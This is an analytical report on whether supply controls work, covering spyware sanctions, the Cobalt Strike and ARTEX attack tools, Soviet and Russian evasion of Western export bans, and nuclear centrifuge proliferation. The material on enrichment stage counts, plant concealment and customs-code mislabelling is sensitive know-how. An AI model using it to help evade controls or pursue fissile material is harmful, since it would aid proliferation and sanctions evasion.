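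The harm to spyware vendors is clearer in individual cases. *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that Candiru paid lawyers and lobbyists between 2021 and 2024 to get it off the Entity List, which suggests the listing hurt it. In April 2025 the American firm Integrity Partners bought Candiru for $30 million, reportedly to "bypass US sanctions". Publicity can hurt as much as an official penalty. Equus Technologies, an Israeli vendor, lost customers after Google named it in 2017, then changed its name to MerlinX and became part of another company. In 2023, after Citizen Lab and Microsoft exposed its methods, QuaDream said it would close, although it is still on Israel's company register.

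The pressure on Intellexa has been uneven. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on Hamou and two other executives. An American official said all three had shown they were separating themselves from the group, according to a Reuters story in Newsmax, *Trump Administration Removes Spyware-linked Execs From Sanctions List* (2025). If true, that is the result sanctions on individuals are meant to produce. Dilian stayed on the list, and on 26 February 2026 a Greek court convicted him and three others linked to the company of illegal access to computer systems and related offences. Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, notes that Thanasis Koukakis, a journalist spied on with Predator, waited almost five years for the ruling.

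Dark Reading's *Commercial Spyware Use Roars Back Despite Sanctions* says the American measures "worked for a time" before the sanctioned sellers returned. The measures seem to have raised costs and caused some delay, but there is little evidence that they kept spyware from abusers, since a government that loses one vendor can approach another.

### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike dates from 2012, and Fortra, an American security company, has owned it since 2020. Fortra vets buyers before it sells them a licence, but criminals download older versions from illegal marketplaces after someone has removed the licence protection. In 2021, attackers used one of these "cracked" copies against Ireland's public health service, took over more than 80 per cent of its computer system and demanded a ransom. Microsoft counted some 1.5 million devices that criminals had tried to infect using cracked copies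 over about two years.

Customer vetting had therefore failed against ransomware gangs, but their copies of Cobalt Strike still depended on servers that defenders could find. An attacker needs a server to send commands to the infected machines, and it usually sits with an ordinary hosting company and can be visible to anyone who scans the internet. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) announced in April that Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share warnings, were working to remove the rogue copies. They sued, seized more than 200 internet domains and redirected the traffic to harmless machines. They also automated finding rogue copies and notifying the hosts. In July 2024 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced that an international operation had taken down nearly 600 servers.

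Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (March 2025) reported that the number of unauthorised copies had fallen by 80 per cent in two years, and that those in the United States now lasted less than a week. According to ITPro, the 80 per cent figure refers to copies observed in use each day. It comes from the company whose reputation was at stake, and it measures copies rather than attacks, so a gang that hid its servers better would lower the total without doing any less harm. Still, hiding servers and replacing them every few days both take effort, so the campaign made a pirated tool harder to use years after the copies had begun circulating.

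It is unclear how many of the criminals changed tools, but they had alternatives. The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* (2025) describes an intrusion lasting nearly two months in which the attackers used both Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel, a rival commercial product that had also leaked. Ransomware gangs have also used Sliver, an open-source program that does a similar job and is free for anyone to use.

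### A tool with no customers to vet

A publisher who gives a tool away has no customers to vet and can only stop publishing it. The developer of ARTEX, an open-source attack program that uses AI, stopped on 8 October 2026, after security companies had linked it to government-aligned intrusions. An English translation appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub the same day, and users had copied the project there more than 6,900 times by 24 November.

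Each ARTEX user has to run a web page, or console, to control the program. Every console displays the same small icon, so researchers can find the exposed ones. They counted 8,427 between June and 24 November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Many belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and a console that moves to a new address counts twice. But some users are criminals, including a group that began using ARTEX against financial firms in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026).

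The figures don't show that the withdrawal backfired, although the headline suggests it did. Fewer than 10 new consoles a week appeared in August, yet the total had reached 831 by the time the developer withdrew the code. Most of those probably appeared in the preceding few weeks, so the surge had already begun, and the press reports that alarmed the developer may also have been advertising the program. The withdrawal did not visibly slow the spread, as it came too late to affect the copies already made.

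### Exploits that their keeper lost

Some of the most powerful hacking tools were never on sale. The NSA collected exploits for its own use, and in 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish material stolen from it. In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. WannaCry, a self-spreading program launched on 12 May, used EternalBlue to infect computers, then locked their files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to turn patients away. The American and British governments later attributed the attack to North Korea. The Atlantic Council lists Russia, China and North Korea among the governments that have used EternalBlue.

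North Korea thus got a top-class exploit for free, although it might never have found the flaw by itself. The NSA had every reason to keep the exploit secret and far better security than a software company, yet it still lost control of it. Vetting customers is therefore no protection if the holder cannot secure its own tools. But the exploit had lost some of its value by then, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw in March 2017, a month before the release. WannaCry could spread only to computers without the fix, but enough owners had not installed it for the attack to spread.

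### Copies and services

A copied hacking tool, unlike a supplied one, doesn't come with new exploits to replace those that stop working. Criminals used exploits from the spyware company Hacking Team's stolen files within days, but Adobe and other companies then repaired the flaws. The files contained everything the company had on the day of the theft, but nothing that its engineers and suppliers would find later. Similarly, a government that loses its spyware vendor may keep the program, but the program will stop working on new phones unless another supplier steps in.

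A vendor can therefore take back much of what it has sold. Paragon cut ties with its Italian customers in 2025 after the scandal there, and nobody had to track down copies. Few vendors do this without outside pressure, because abusive customers pay as well as others, and resellers now offer some of the training and infrastructure that a customer would lose. So governments have to apply the pressure, and it can work only if the vendors' host governments do so.

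Spyware controls at least have few vendors to target. The Atlantic Council found 49 over three decades. The founders of vendors and their suppliers had been involved in an average of 2.2 companies each, so a conviction or visa ban can still affect someone who moves to another firm. By contrast, about 4,200 ARTEX consoles were online in the week to 24 November alone. Closing one leaves the others running, and its operator can set up a new one from the same files.

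## What did embargoed armies get past Western controls, and at what price?

If Cody is right about hardware, machine tools and computer chips should be easier to control than software. Western governments have twice relied on hardware controls, first to hold back the Soviet army and then the Russian one. They embargoed the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, and they have banned exports of many goods to Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Both armies still obtained a great deal, but they often got it late, paid extra or ended up with something worse, and there are figures for some of this.

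### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, ran the earlier embargo. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. According to Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989), they had no treaty, only a "gentlemen's agreement", and each enforced the rules through its own laws. They kept three secret lists, covering atomic items, munitions and dual-use goods. CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff in Paris and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

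A firm that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc for civilian use applied to its own government. If the government favoured the sale, it asked the other members for an exception, which any of them could refuse. Removing an item from the lists also took a unanimous vote. Members therefore had to keep some controls they no longer believed in, which they enforced half-heartedly. In the 1980s the US Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

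CoCom allowed thousands of exceptions to its export controls each year during the détente of the 1970s, according to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Texas National Security Review, 2025). In one case, the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles. The sale had official approval, as did much of the trade in Italian spyware.

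After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its CoCom partners to stop granting the Soviet Union exceptions to export controls. An expert panel that reviewed the system in 1987 called it "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" in the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. The panel thought the main weakness was sales to countries outside CoCom, because few members checked what happened to the goods there.

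### The Soviet shopping list

The Soviet Union built a bureaucracy to acquire Western technology. In 1963 the KGB, its main intelligence service, set up Directorate T for the purpose. The fullest public account of the effort is the US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). According to Lind and Mastanduno, the department's calculations relied on the Farewell documents, which a former engineer in Directorate T had passed to the West.

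Weapon designers in 12 Soviet industries requested particular items from the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw arms production. The commission compiled the requests into a list, set a budget for each and assigned them to collectors, including the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU), the spy agencies of Eastern Europe, and Soviet trade and science bodies. One entry from the mid-1970s was for technical documents on IBM's 370 computers, which the Soviets were copying. The commission reserved about half a billion roubles a year for the list, which the department equated to $1.4 billion. The department estimated that 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 documents obtained each year were unclassified, such as NASA studies and conference papers.

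A second programme bought production equipment in bulk, and CoCom's rules were a serious obstacle to it. The KGB bribed customs and trade officials, placed agents in Western firms, set up dummy companies and left much of the work to freelance traders. One of these traders, a West German named Richard Mueller, ran more than 75 firms in several countries and met his Soviet clients in Moscow to hide what he was doing. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least tens of millions of dollars. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviets seven large American computers bought through dummy firms in South Africa and West Germany, but Sweden and West Germany seized much of the shipment. The department identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries involved in this trade. In about ten years the Soviets acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking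 equipment, though CoCom did not control all of it.

The department's figures count failures too, which is rare in cases like this. In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year for specific items, and its collectors fully or partly met about a third of them. The rest stayed on the list. The department took this as strong evidence that Western security measures and export controls were working, though some requests may have failed because the collectors were busy or incompetent.

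If every open request had a one-in-three chance of success each year, about 44 per cent would still be open after two years and 13 per cent after five. The easy requests presumably succeeded first, so the hard ones would have taken longer than this suggests. The Soviet Union was about as determined and well funded as an actor can be, and on these figures it could expect to get most of what it asked for, but often years late.

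### Eight machines in Leningrad

The best-known breach of the embargo involved submarine propellers. Navies find submarines largely by listening for them, and a smoothly milled propeller makes less noise. Milling one takes a large computer-controlled machine that can move in many directions, or axes, at once. CoCom banned the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes to the Soviet bloc.

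*The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (King's College London, 2014) traces the sale to Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links, which approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office. Wako Koeki then went to Toshiba Machine, which was just over half owned by the electronics giant Toshiba Corporation. Toshiba Machine had refused Soviet requests before but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment.

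In April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, brokered the export.

The sellers lied on the export forms rather than use a third country or a front company. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a less capable two-axis model to a civilian plant in Leningrad that made electric power equipment. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controls were for simpler machines. The goods went to a shipyard, where Kongsberg's employees restored the machines to the banned standard, The Christian Science Monitor reported. In 1984 Toshiba Machine shipped four smaller five-axis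 machines, worth $10.7 million, and called them drilling machines. The Japanese ministry let both sales through without question.

According to a chronology by Timewell, a Japanese company, a former trading-house employee reported the sellers to CoCom's chair in a letter in December 1985. The Japanese ministry interviewed the people involved ten times, but they kept to their story, and in March 1986 it reported that it had found no clear grounds for suspicion. It began a full investigation only in March 1987, after the United States had raised the matter. Toshiba Machine then admitted that the machines had nine axes. King's College London gives two versions of the discovery, which may both be true. In one, the informant had first tried to blackmail his colleagues, and in the other, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. According to Time, a law firm that Toshiba Corporation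 hired to investigate reported that whistle-blowers had been stifled and records burned.

Japan and Norway imposed heavy punishments, but only after the first machines had been working in Leningrad for more than three years. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, over three times the value of the two contracts. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

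It is much harder to say how much the sale helped the Soviet navy. The Pentagon said that undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion, and King's College London cites estimates of up to $100 billion. Estimates that differ a hundredfold are hardly more than guesses, and the highest ones helped members of Congress who wanted to ban Toshiba's products. Toshiba had an interest in playing down the damage, and its investigators reported that employees had seen French propeller-milling machines in the Soviet Union in 1983. An American official replied that Soviet submarines became quiet only after the Toshiba machines arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba: Soviets Already Had Technology*.

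Other findings suggest that the Toshiba machines were not the only reason Soviet submarines became quieter. In 1985 the Defense Department had listed a Western acoustic analyser, obtained by the GRU, as a help in quieting submarines. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Much of that equipment ended up in military plants. Firms in several countries had evidently been evading the ban on these machines for a decade, so the Soviet navy might well have quieted its submarines without Toshiba, though perhaps more slowly.

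### How large was the gap?

American officials tried to measure the embargo's effect in years of technological lead. In 1978 Maurice Mountain estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He directed the Defense Department's work on export controls, so he was in effect assessing his own office. In 1985 the department said that illegal and legal purchases of equipment had cut the West's lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years. The department was by then pressing for tighter controls, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who presented the findings, complained that the West was "subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union", the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported.

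The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because a lead of at least ten years in the mid-1970s could hardly have shrunk to five or less by 1978. Mountain and the department may have been measuring different things, since a country can be close behind in designing chips but far behind in making them reliably by the million. Either way, these numbers are only rough estimates.

John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said in 1982 that the Soviets had obtained about 75 per cent of their militarily significant Western items through their intelligence services. The Defense Department later credited the Soviet and East European services with 60 to 70 per cent of all the requests met, and about 90 per cent of the most significant. The CIA had an obvious interest in stressing the threat from foreign spies, but the two sets of figures are at least roughly similar.

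The figure measures more than theft, because McMahon included information that Soviet officers had gathered openly. It is also weak evidence of whether the embargo worked. Spies would account for a large share of what got through if CoCom had blocked most ordinary purchases, and probably a smaller share if it had blocked very few, because Soviet buyers could then have simply bought the goods.

### What the Soviet economy could use

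Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not absorb the technology it acquired. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing an unfamiliar process put the quota at risk by interrupting production. They also had no competitors who would take their customers if they kept the old process. Factories had few links with other industries that could supply parts and materials. In one chemical plant, the managers made the British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands, three turns and the direction.

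Copying also kept the Soviets behind, because Western firms had moved on to newer technology by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western plant. The Soviets copied one Intel microprocessor so closely that they gave their version nearly the same part number. But the Defense Department predicted in 1985 that copying would get much harder once chips contained hundreds of thousands of connections, and that the gap with the West would widen again.

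Soviet organisations also competed for smuggled goods. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer, often bidding against one another.

The chemical plants are good evidence for Lind and Mastanduno, because the Soviets had bought that equipment openly from British firms. The embargo can't explain why they used it badly. The argument is weaker for the armed forces, which got the best engineers and the first call on materials, and which Lind and Mastanduno themselves consider reasonably capable of innovation. By the Soviets' own reckoning, documents on the American F-18 fighter saved their radar designers some five years. (The Defense Department warned that Soviet managers tended to inflate such savings, although it thought these estimates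 were on the whole conservative.)

Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of Soviet technology imports, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped to delay progress. That is compatible with Lind and Mastanduno's explanation, since a country that takes years to make use of a machine is further behind if the machine also arrives years late. Nobody has managed to separate the effects of late arrival and slow use, and Lind and Mastanduno say it would be difficult. They think the difference matters today because they regard China as far better than the Soviet Union at absorbing foreign technology.

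Whether CoCom worked therefore depends partly on its aim. Galeev and Sastry say it worked for practical purposes. Lind and Mastanduno say it clearly failed if its aim was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military rival, but plausibly helped the West keep its technological lead.

### Western chips in Russian missiles

In 2022 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined 27 modern Russian military systems that Ukraine had captured or that Russia had fired at it, including cruise missiles, communications equipment and electronic warfare systems. Byrne, Somerville and colleagues report in *Silicon Lifeline* that these systems contained at least 450 types of foreign-made microelectronic component. American companies appear to have made 317 of them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified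 in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). The others came from firms in East Asia and Europe. Somerville said that Russia did not seem able to make many of the critical parts itself, at least not to the same standard and in large numbers.

The discovery mostly shows how much Russia depended on foreign parts, though many people took it as proof that sanctions had failed. Russia had lost or fired these weapons in the first months of the war, so it must have built most of them before the invasion and the new bans. Many of the components were also ordinary commercial chips, and some of these were still free of export controls months after the invasion, according to Reuters reporting summarised by B4Ukraine, a campaign group. Reuters found more telling evidence in Russian customs records, which show that more than 15,000 shipments of Western electronic components reached Russia between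 the invasion and the end of May 2022, with Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments among the manufacturers.

Espreso's *British intelligence* (2024) reports that, two years into the war, British intelligence believed Russia had increased production of the munitions it used most, such as artillery shells, but still expected sanctions to affect more sophisticated systems. Byrne and colleagues had thought that the right policies could make the damage to Russia's military permanent, which did not happen with simpler weapons.

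### Through Armenia, Turkey and China

Since 2022 Russia has replaced its Western suppliers in two ways. The simpler, which breaks no rule, is to buy a similar product from a country that has imposed no sanctions, usually China. The other is to divert Western products through such countries. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026), a research review by an economist at the Bank of Finland, reports that several statistical studies trace Western goods through Central Asia, the Caucasus, Turkey, the Middle East and China. Studies of Russia's arms industry, including work by the Kyiv School of Economics, find that it still obtains Western components. Some traders declare a banned item under the customs code of a permitted one. This is easier because 40 per cent of the EU's pre-invasion trade with Russia is still free of sanctions, which leaves many permitted codes to choose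 from.

Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found in *Working Around Sanctions*, a paper from the French research centre CEPII, that China's share of Russia's imports of the sanctioned products rose from 25 per cent in 2021 to more than 63 per cent in 2023. Sales from Turkey more than tripled, and sales from Armenia rose about elevenfold from a low base. The paper gives the example of radio navigation equipment, which Armenia bought from sanctioning countries and resold to Russia.

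They then counted a product as fully replaced if the volume of other countries' extra sales to Russia in 2023 at least equalled the volume that sanctioning countries had stopped selling since 2021. By this measure, Russia fully replaced 37 per cent of all sanctioned products and 73 per cent of strategic goods, such as chips and bearings, which the European Commission lists as found in Russian weapons or needed to make them. Russia thus did best at replacing the goods that the sanctioning governments most wanted to withhold. One would expect this if the Russian state gives military goods priority over consumer goods such as perfume, which was also sanctioned.

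### What Russia paid

Emlinger and Lefebvre also estimated the mark-up by comparing what Russia and other countries paid for the same product from the same place, before and after the invasion. This should remove the effect of worldwide inflation. Russian import prices rose by 13 per cent on average, and by 122 per cent for strategic goods. Transport and insurance for strategic goods from countries that had not imposed sanctions also became much more expensive relative to the value of the goods.

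Other estimates are lower but still high. Simola reports that prices of sanctioned goods from China rose by 40 to 60 per cent more than prices of other products, while those from Central Asian countries doubled. The estimates differ partly because the studies cover different goods and sellers. All of these prices are customs values divided by quantities, so they can also change when the mix of goods within a category changes. The export bans were not the only cause of the increases, because financial sanctions and the war itself also made it harder to trade with Russia.

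Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute most of the general rise in Russia's import prices to wider profit margins, and find that the detours and middlemen used for evasion do not explain it. Once Western firms had left the Russian market, the remaining suppliers could charge more. China supplies about half of Russia's imports, so it gains a good deal from sanctions it has not joined.

Russia also seems to get worse goods. Emlinger and Lefebvre infer this from the low prices of Russia's new suppliers. Before the invasion, imports from the countries that later imposed sanctions cost on average 78 per cent more than the same types of product from elsewhere. The inference is weak by itself, because a low price may only reflect lower production costs. But Simola cites surveys in which Russian firms say substitutes, especially Chinese ones, are often of lower quality.

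### How much got through?

Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade sanctions*, used Russian customs records, company accounts, railway shipments and government contracts to compare sanctioned imports with others, before and after the invasion. Imports that the bans covered directly, such as a particular machine from Germany, fell by 55 per cent (62 per cent in the paper's non-technical summary). Some of the trade moved to other routes and suppliers, but Russia's total imports of the sanctioned products were still down by 27 per cent through 2023. Firms that had relied on the banned imports produced 14 per cent less, and competitors did not make up the difference. Firms in the military supply chain had similar declines.

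These results seem to conflict with Emlinger and Lefebvre's finding that the value of Russia's imports of sanctioned products had grown. They used a different data source and list of products, and higher prices inflate the value of imports even when quantities fall. The two studies agree that most sanctioned products were not fully replaced (37 per cent were), and Simola draws the same conclusion from the wider research.

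Emlinger and Lefebvre measure Russia's purchases against what it bought in 2021, but an army at war needs far more chips and bearings than it did in peacetime. Even if Russia bought as many in 2023 as in 2021, it may have met only part of its needs. Simola concludes that sanctions have limited Russia's access to technology and raised the cost of its war, but not by enough to stop it.

Better enforcement might widen the shortfall. Cytera, an electronics executive who writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that some leakage is inevitable, but that allied governments could raise its cost and cut its volume by sharing data and policing the main routes together. The slow reaction to the Toshiba sale gives this some support, since one ministry accepted false papers and then could not disprove the sellers' story.

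### Tools and parts

Modern Russia has found replacements much faster than the Soviet Union did. CoCom's members made most of the advanced technology that Moscow wanted, whereas China stayed out of the 2022 sanctions. Soviet collectors filled only about a third of their list each year, while Russia had replaced most strategic goods, at least by volume, within two years. But the Soviets often got the best equipment, as with Toshiba's machines, and the Defense Department described the fees they paid to smugglers as "lucrative, but not outrageous". Their main burden was probably the apparatus for finding and stealing technology, and the long wait. Russia waits less, but pays about double for many military parts and often gets inferior ones.

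The two embargoes also covered different kinds of goods. A milling machine can make propellers for years, so eight of them gave the Soviet navy a lasting ability that stopping further sales would not have taken away. A 1976 report for the Pentagon had similarly argued that the United States should worry less about finished products than about the know-how to design and manufacture them. A chip in a missile, by contrast, is destroyed when the missile explodes, so Russia has to buy another for the next missile and will pay the mark-up each time until it can make its own. Chips are probably a small part of a missile's cost, though, so doubling their price may not reduce the number of missiles by much, and a shortage of the right chips would reduce it more.

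## Did supply controls stop states from building nuclear weapons?

Russia has to buy new chips for every missile it fires, but a state that wants a nuclear weapon needs only a small amount of fissile material, and once it has a plant to make that material it can keep producing more. Governments have tried to control the means of making fissile material since 1945, and the results are easier to count than for most technology controls. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built some and then gave them up.

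### Why the material is the hard part

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms can split in a rapid chain reaction. Producing this material is the most difficult step in building a bomb, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). It can be either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, a rare form, from the 0.7 per cent found in nature to around 90 per cent. The common form, uranium-238, behaves the same way chemically, so enrichment plants have to separate the two using their small difference in weight.

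A gas centrifuge enriches uranium in a tube that spins at very high speed. Operators feed in a uranium gas, the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, and the machine draws off one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer. One pass achieves little, so a plant links its machines in stages and sends the richer stream from each stage to the next. Enriching natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 means raising the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 about 1,250 times. If each stage raises it by 23 per cent, 35 stages are enough, and Wood and colleagues estimate that even first-generation centrifuges need only 30 to 40. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, gains so little at each stage that it needs thousands.

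Centrifuge plants are also easier to hide. A centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts of power per square metre, roughly as much as a restaurant, compared with about 10,000 for a diffusion plant. It leaks very little gas and can sit in an ordinary industrial building. It also has a civilian use, because most nuclear power stations run on slightly enriched uranium. A plant big enough to fuel one large reactor could instead make material for dozens of bombs a year, and its owner could begin the switch within days.

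### What the suppliers agreed

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The test showed American officials how easily exports for civilian nuclear power could contribute to a bomb, and the main exporting countries soon formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members follow common guidelines. A "trigger list" covers items designed for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment equipment. Members should export these only under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and accounts for nuclear material. Since 1992 a second list has covered dual-use goods, including strong metals and precision machine tools.

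Those metals matter because a centrifuge's output rises steeply with its speed, and a fast rotor needs a material that is strong and light. A state that can't buy such materials may still build a centrifuge, but probably a slow one.

The group has a broader membership than the coalition against Russia. Its chairman wrote to the IAEA in 2016 on behalf of China and Russia as well as the Western exporters. Pakistan has never belonged to it.

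### Khan and his customers

When India exploded its device, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan was working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, German and Dutch company that enriches uranium for power stations. His job gave him access to blueprints of its centrifuges, and he copied them and took the copies home. He used them and his business contacts in Europe to build the plant that made the material for Pakistan's first bomb. The United States and its allies had agreed in 1960 to keep centrifuge work secret, but this did not stop the theft, according to the National Security Archive, an American research group that publishes declassified documents.

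Khan later sold old Pakistani centrifuge parts and blueprints on the black market. After the trade came to light, Braun and Chyba examined the secret dealings among Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Libya, with leads running through Malaysia, South Africa and Turkey. Developing countries were supplying one another, and the controls were poorly suited to stopping them because they were designed for a world with a few rich exporters.

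Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints and components in 1987 and kept the programme secret for 15 years. In April 2006, 19 years after the first delivery, it began testing its first complete cascade of 164 linked centrifuges. Expansion was much faster, and by 2014 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges.

Libya also bought from Khan. According to *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012), Libya acquired all the items in Khan's catalogue, but a 2005 American government report found that it could not "put them together and make them work". Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up the project in 2003 after talks with Britain and the United States. Inspectors then found much of the equipment still in its packing crates, and most of it went to the United States.

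Libya and Iran had the same supplier, so the difference in their progress must come from what they did with the goods. That difference is smaller than it looks, though, because when Libya gave up, Iran had held Khan's designs for 16 years and still had not run a full cascade. Libya might have got further with more time, although it had left crates unopened, which suggests it was not working quickly.

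North Korea's dealings with Khan are the least well documented. North Korea made the material for its first bombs in a reactor, and in 2008 Wood and colleagues could still cite no evidence that it had an enrichment plant. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges. Iraq turned Khan down because it feared a trap. Instead, several disaffected German engineers helped it build a modified version of an old Urenco machine just before the Gulf War of 1991.

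Khan's customers ended up with very different results, from a large enrichment industry in Iran to equipment still in crates in Libya. Pakistan itself got the bomb. Khan's buyers had to evade the controls, but doing so did not by itself give them a working plant.

### Can anyone build a centrifuge?

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former State Department adviser, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without controlled imports or foreign help like Khan's. The design dates from the 1960s, and ordinary factories now have better tools than its inventors had.

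Kemp studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran (MIT News, *3 Questions*). He found that 14 countries got centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources" (Nextgov, *Expert*, 2014). Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA who sympathises with Kemp's view, gives a slightly different count in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*: 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help.

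Some of the teams were tiny. Australia's programme began with two people and had no more than six researchers in its first three years. Brazil's began with between ten and twenty. Kemp, quoted by Milan (2025) in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to supply one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million. The $20 million is probably a minimum, since Brazil had spent about $250 million by 2005, although on a larger programme.

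Much of the necessary knowledge was never secret. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union and then rebuilt his machine at the University of Virginia. His 1960 report on it was unclassified, and Iraq's team later obtained a copy.

The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a once-secret American study which judged that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a covert centrifuge plant, though foreign help would speed the work. The United States had already blocked a German sale of centrifuges to Brazil in 1954, as the National Security Archive recounts elsewhere, but German machines were running there by March 1959. The refusal seems to have delayed Brazil by about five years.

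Kemp does not want to abolish controls. They slow a state down by forcing it to develop centrifuges itself and to find and fix its own mistakes, and they make good centrifuges harder to build. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* puts the output of early aluminium and steel models at one separative work unit (a measure of enrichment) a year or less, and that of the carbon-fibre machines Urenco had by 2004 at close to 100. A state restricted to the basic design might therefore need a hundred times as many machines for the same output, with more parts to make and more chances of being noticed. That may be tolerable for a first bomb, which needs little material.

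Kemp's argument relies mostly on countries that did not cause alarm, which weakens it. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a conference presentation, argues that the countries that did cause alarm (Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea) could not make centrifuges themselves and depended on illicit purchases abroad.

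Kemp could reply that these countries bought because buying was quicker, and that they would have managed alone if they had to. That is plausible for Iran, which has plenty of engineers, but less so for Libya, which couldn't assemble what it had bought. Kemp makes an exception for Libya, and possibly Iraq, because he thinks their political and bureaucratic institutions held them back. And if buying was quicker, controls still caused delay by making buying harder.

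Most countries that can make bomb material have chosen not to build a bomb. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe, 2015) finds that over five decades such states have tended to delay building a weapon or never build one. Kemp concludes that governments should worry less about supply and more about why states want nuclear weapons, whether for security or status.

### Why did programmes slow down?

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, found that recent bomb projects have been slower than the early ones, though they ought to have been faster if the technology has become so easy. Seven countries began dedicated weapons projects before 1970, and all seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Ten have begun since 1970, and only three had succeeded by 2012, after about 17 years on average. Of the other seven, six had given up and Iran's outcome was still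 undecided. Only one of the six, Iraq, had made much progress.

Hymans mainly blames management for the failures. Scientists and engineers work well when their bosses respect their judgement. Most rulers who have sought the bomb since the 1960s have instead relied on fear and greed, in states where officials survive by keeping quiet. National wealth matters less. China got the bomb although it was very poor and had a famine during the project, while Iraq and Libya spent oil money for decades and failed.

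Iraq is his best-documented case. Saddam Hussein put his son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, in charge of the programme in the 1980s. Kamel had rival teams duplicate one another's work and abruptly ordered changes of method. In 1987 he asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The man expected it to take two years but said one, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first test run. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapon-grade uranium.

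Hymans considers export controls as a rival explanation for the slowdown but thinks they mattered less. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970. In his view, it became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, when suppliers lengthened their control lists and inspectors became more aggressive. The slowdown had begun at least 20 years earlier.

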